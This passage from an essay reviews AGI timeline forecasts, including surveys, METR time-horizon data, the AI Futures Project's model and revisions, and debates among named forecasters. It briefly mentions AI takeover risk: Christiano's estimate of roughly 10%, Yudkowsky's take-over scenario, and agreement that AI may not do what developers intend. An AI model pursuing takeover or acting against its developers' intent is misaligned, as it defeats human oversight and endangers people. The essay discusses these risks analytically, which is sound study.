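Long-range forecasts of AGI have no track record yet, but some of the same people have made short-range forecasts, and AI has already progressed faster than several of these predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. The Institute chose this example from 172 questions because it was surprising, so it doesn't show that the forecasters were usually wrong. It does count in favour of the experts, who thought the result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

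In the spring of 2026, the Institute's panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon that the Institute gives as 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had expected the increase to take more than eight months, but nearly all of it came in less than three weeks. METR's results arrive in large jumps, so the forecasters may have been unlucky with the timing, but they had not expected so large a jump so soon.

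Forecasters have sometimes erred in the other direction. Of 18 shorter-term tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers gave later dates for 15 when it asked again in 2022 and 2023. Long-range dates have also moved both ways. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave machines an even chance of reaching a high level of intelligence around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts got 2061 in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 2060 from a 2019 survey, and a small group who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076, though that change could easily be due to chance. By December 2024 the date was back to 2042, about where Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put it twelve years before. The surveys used different definitions and samples, so these dates don't show one steady trend.

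Since 2022, however, nearly all the large revisions have been towards earlier dates. If forecasters were using the evidence well, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. A forecaster who expects to move her date five years earlier next year should move it now. A few revisions in the same direction are therefore a reason to suspect that the median forecasts change too slowly, though they aren't proof of a bias, because AI may have produced several surprises in a row.

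The age of the answers makes this worse. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. In October 2025, Grace still promised in *FAQ* that the results would come soon. Between the survey and its publication, the best 50% time horizon on METR's chart went from under an hour to at least 16 hours. News reports in the autumn of 2026 could therefore present 2042 as a new forecast even though the people who made it had never used most of the AI systems then on sale. The tournament has the same problem, since its forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

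It is also unclear whom the samples represent. In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A 10% response rate needn't bias the result, and in 2023 most of the groups that Grace and colleagues checked had responded at similar rates. But AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers, and the leading companies now publish less, so the survey probably under-represents the people who know the newest systems best. Those people may also be too optimistic about their own work, and AI researchers in general may have chosen the field because they expected it to succeed. These biases would push the forecast date in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

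The sources are also less independent than they look. In the 2022 tournament, teams defended their forecasts by citing Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey, Kurzweil, and Cotra's estimates. One team argued that it might be wise to defer to people who had thought about the question longer. Deferring is sensible for a single forecaster, but it means that similar dates from several groups may reflect one repeated opinion rather than independent confirmation.

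Better questions would help more than larger samples. Someone who answers "2050" may expect AGI late, or may expect it soon but think the panel will take decades to agree that it has arrived. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Institute that avoids some of this ambiguity. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI reached certain levels in tests of its research ability. Two people can then find out whether they agree about what would follow, even if they expect AI to reach those levels in different decades.

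## Named forecasters, their revisions and their debates

A panel's median doesn't show the reasoning behind each answer, but a few forecasters publish theirs in detail, argue with each other in public and announce when they change their minds. This makes it easier to see what divides them.

### The older argument about take-off

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated AI take-off on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours, because a few deep insights would let a machine rewrite itself. Hanson thought intelligence depended on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, too many for one team to build. He expected firms to buy and copy these from each other, so growth would speed up across the whole economy rather than inside one project.

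Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected explosive change and disagreed mainly about where it would start. One general method, training a large network, has since turned out to work for almost every subject, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Hanson's view fits better with the networks' reliance on an enormous amount of human writing and on data centres that cost billions, and with the fact that several companies stay within months of each other.

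Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training technique behind modern chatbots, argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that does nearly as much, because many companies are looking for profitable uses. He counts take-off as "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate, so even a slow take-off would bring the fastest economic growth in history.

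In conversations published in late 2021, Yudkowsky replied that regulation and habit would keep AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough to take over, so there might be no economic boom as a warning. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect slow adoption, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted both equally should then have trusted Yudkowsky about twice as much, at least on the speed of progress. The result is weaker evidence about whether progress comes in sudden jumps, because a Google DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier.

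Christiano's own test, that world output should double over four years before it first doubles in one, now looks likely to fail if take-off comes soon. World output is growing by about 3% a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, there would have been no four-year doubling first.

### How the AI Futures Model works

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarises it: coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario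 was published.

A blogger called titotal criticized the calculations behind the scenario in June 2025, particularly a curve on which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group conceded a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticism. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then presented a new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

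The AI Futures Model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The model projects "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the software. It also estimates how much effective compute a company needs to reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

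In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Even with unlimited free code, a company has a limited number of chips. If better taste makes each experiment twice as informative, the same chips produce twice as much progress, so taste can partly make up for scarce compute. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

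The third stage is a feedback loop: better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and taste, and these improvements produce better software. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, as in the growth equation. In August 2026 the group also accounted for the training runs a company needs before it can benefit from new software, which lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast take-offs. Ord's argument about generation times supports the same conclusion.

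### Setting the date for automated coding

The date for the Automated Coder depends on a judgement about where to put the threshold. The group at first used METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the 80% horizon required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he now estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

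A simple extrapolation still gives a later date than Kokotajlo's median, which was mid-2028. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. If a year is 2,000 working hours, a one-year horizon is nearly 11 doublings away, and the extrapolation reaches it in September 2029. Kokotajlo must have been expecting growth to speed up, or relying on other evidence.

The group preferred another method by August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, thought the excess doubled every five months, and put the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

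log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. If the current uplift is 1.04 instead of 2, the same calculation gives spring 2030. His lower bound was 1.04, based on METR's second trial with programmers. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys might support, the calculation gives November 2027. Small disagreements about how much AI helps programmers can move the date by more than two years.

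The group also tried anchoring the forecast to company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the thresholds for all three, so the agreement is less impressive than if outsiders had set them.

### Twenty months of revisions

The table lists the milestones separately, because comparing a date for automated coding with one for superintelligence would make it look as if someone had revised a forecast when nobody had. TED-AI, or "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first row describes a scenario, and the others give the forecasters' own estimates. A dash means only that the row has no separate date for comparison.

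| Published | Automated Coder | SAR | TED-AI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | Early 2027 | September 2027 | Superintelligence by early 2028 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | TED-AI about 1.5 years sooner than in January |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo by the end of 2028, Lifland about 2030 | – |
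| November 2026 | – | 2027 for all of them | 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave it a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's equivalent range began at nearly the same time but ended in April 2030, about 40 years earlier than Lifland's.

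The group also compared events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. Uplift was much further behind in February, at 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. METR's report on Anthropic later suggested that AI was contributing far more to research than the group had thought.

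### The November update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress there to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

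Kwa borrowed a formula from Greenblatt that implies researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

All the authors now expect SAR in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
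| Continue the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

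The earliest date needs the most caution. Of 10,000 possible futures the model generates for Kokotajlo, fewer than 400 contain a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Keeping only the futures that match the estimate therefore relies on rare cases in which the model's assumptions happened to produce rapid acceleration. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They tried to work out why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

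The straight-line forecast is harder to dismiss because it requires Anthropic's recent pace only to continue, without accelerating further. But that pace might not last if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Most of the methods also rely on Anthropic's data, so six similar dates are weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be.

The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6 across the range of speed-ups METR considered plausible. Lifland and colleagues said they had hurried to publish and might have made modelling errors, but they thought it very unlikely that any errors were large enough to change the main conclusions.

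Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz thinks people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying that their research had accelerated. But in his review of the new forecasts, he gives SAR in 2027 a little less than a 50% chance and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

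Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the alarmed forecasters as a small, closely connected circle. Christiano and Cotra, for example, are married. So when several of them revise their dates in the same week, this is partly because one piece of news has spread through the group.

### Christiano's forecast

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. His views on this subject are his own. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of three public lectures in Toronto. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress had risen over two months from even odds to about two-thirds, based on low-confidence data.

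Christiano gave a more specific forecast in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the following week. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. In the lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to derive it from.

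Part of his evidence is a test by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that uses real freelance jobs of about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably, and he said they now did about 40%. The use of real jobs partly answers Naam's complaint that benchmarks are too tidy. But, as with FrontierMath, a sharp rise in scores on one test doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving faster.

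He also cites mathematics, where he thinks AI brought more progress in October 2026 than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning might progress similarly, although it is messier and depends more on compute. Companies are also investing far more in automating machine learning.

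A mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, and an AI can try thousands of arguments with little compute. But a new way of training a large model may need weeks on expensive chips before anyone knows whether it works. The sudden progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI can transform a research field once it becomes capable enough, but weaker evidence that machine learning will be next.

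Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years, though he accepts that it can't continue at this pace forever. He and Kokotajlo therefore both take an intelligence explosion in 2027 seriously, but Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, so he thinks it probably won't arrive that soon.

### Forecasters outside that circle

Patel had argued for about a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job makes it much less useful than it looks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still defends that view, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. These positions are compatible if one expects companies to add the missing ability soon.

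Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. By December he was writing that AI had "dramatically refactored" the programmer's profession, as Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* His opinion of coding agents had changed a lot, but that doesn't by itself imply an earlier date for AGI. Someone who thinks AGI also needs continual learning and good judgement could be astonished by a coding tool and still expect AGI around 2035.

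In September 2026 more than twenty researchers signed a joint paper on the pace of AI progress. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, according to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Academics and senior people at rival companies evidently agree that this possibility is worth planning for. But a tentative extrapolation is a much weaker claim than a median forecast, and signing the paper doesn't commit anyone to the 2028 date.

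### Would steady progress lead to the same place?

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that an intelligence explosion may matter less than the debate implies, because steady progress could eventually produce the same machines. If superintelligence is ten years away at the present pace, it would arrive in one year if AI made research ten times as fast, and in five if AI doubled the pace. With no further speedup from AI, it would still arrive in ten years, around the end of 2036.

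Smith is right that disproving an explosion wouldn't show that superintelligence is impossible, or even that it is very far off. An r slightly below 1, for example, is compatible with both the five-year and the ten-year paths. But his argument assumes that steady progress lasts long enough and leads to the same abilities, which LeCun and others doubt.

The speed matters for other reasons, however. In ten years, governments could pass laws, evaluators could test several generations of models, and companies could correct mistakes before the next generation appeared, but in one year they might have time for very little of this. A lead of a few months over a rival would also mean a far larger gap in capability during an explosion than during steady progress.

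### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil have been comparing forecasts for years. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, they and Cotra estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063).

Erdil has since moved much further than Kokotajlo. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he and Besiroglu expected full automation in 2045 or later. They expected explosive economic growth but thought an intelligence explosion implausible. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil said he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue. He had once thought the leading companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year after a decade, and now expected them to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. If the reports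 about OpenAI and Anthropic are right, each had passed the lower figure in 2026.

By November 2026 Erdil was working at Google DeepMind, and his median for full automation was 2040. Full automation is at least as demanding as automating remote jobs, the milestone in his previous forecast, so his date has probably moved more than twenty years earlier in three years. Kokotajlo's dates moved a few years later, then returned to roughly where they had been in 2023.

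Erdil and Kokotajlo met again in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. They disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel put Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years.

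Erdil traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips and might make ten years of progress in six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that this acceleration would continue for many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, though he admits some uncertainty.

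As a rough example, someone who gives an 80% chance to full automation of AI research before 2029, and a 70% chance to an intelligence explosion if that happens, should give a 56% chance that both happen. Someone else who accepts the 80% but gives the explosion only a 25% chance would end up at 20%. The two would agree almost completely about the next two years of AI research, until it became fully automated.

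The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo is smaller than it sounds when expressed as odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. If Erdil saw evidence that was four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that wasn't, he would move from 20% to 50%. If he started from 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely. Christiano's move from one-half to two-thirds doubled his odds, so two independent pieces of evidence that strong would take someone from 20% to 50%.

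Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how strong each piece of evidence is. METR's report came out three weeks before their conversation but did not close the gap between their views. If Kokotajlo thinks a doubling of the pace at Anthropic is four times as likely if an explosion is coming, and Erdil thinks it is only slightly more likely, the same report will shift their forecasts by very different amounts. They would learn more if each stated in advance how likely he thinks a particular result is under each view.

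Their forecasts for 2027 are one such test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If companies haven't automated AI research by the end of 2027, that will count against Kokotajlo, but only moderately. If one forecaster had given automation by then a 55% chance and another had given it 10%, they would have put the chance of this result at 45% and 90%, so it would favour the second forecaster by a factor of two. If companies did automate AI research by then, that would favour the first by a factor of more than five.

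### Common ground with the "normal technology" side

Kokotajlo also debated Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast, where Narayanan argued that AI is powerful but controllable. Members of both camps then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine *Asterisk* published in late 2025.

They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, which would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They expected AI to do very well on most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what its developers intend, that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

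The statement shows that the two sides can agree on what would follow from strong AGI and still disagree about whether it will arrive soon. *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't predict that strong AGI would bring another slow change like factory electrification, and *AI 2027* doesn't predict that today's kind of AI would remake society without it. High benchmark scores can't settle the argument, because both sides predicted them.

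### What the revisions show

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later at the end of 2025, when it built a new model, and earlier three times in 2026, explaining what had changed each time. A group that gives an event less than a 4% chance and then sees strong evidence of it should revise its forecast a lot, so the size of the November revision isn't a fault in itself.

The forecasts are also unstable because they depend on personal judgments and uncertain assumptions. Kokotajlo changed the threshold for automated coding from a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon because a model impressed him. The December 2025 model gave later dates largely because it assumed little acceleration before coding was fully automated, and one report eleven months later gave evidence against that assumption. Any forecast that extends an exponential curve to a distant threshold is highly sensitive to small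 changes in its starting point or slope. A date of "2027" from such a model is best read as "quite possibly in the next few years".

It is unclear whether the recent revisions correct a lasting bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He would have done fairly well by assuming that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. This counts in favour of forecasters who give early dates, but 18 months of correct forecasts about capabilities don't test anyone's view of what happens once AI does all the research.

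Naam draws the opposite lesson from the records of agents' work at OpenAI and Google. He thinks forecasters had to rely on benchmarks when they had no better data, but should now revise their forecasts towards slower progress. Even if research can speed up while people still check the agents' work, Kokotajlo struggles to explain how AI will run research alone in 2027 if it cannot yet be trusted with most tasks that take a person an hour.

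Politics may affect the dates more than any of this. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development, yet its members are calling for a pause. If governments or companies did pause, 2027 could end without SAR and the forecast would be untested. If a forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a pause, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a pause that prevents it, her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

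The chance of a pause may be the harder of those two numbers to estimate. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews the record of AI forecasters, including Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly anticipated chatbots, written-out reasoning and AI agents. The essay's technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. A five-year pause could move a forecast date from 2027 to 2032 or later without making machine self-improvement any less possible.
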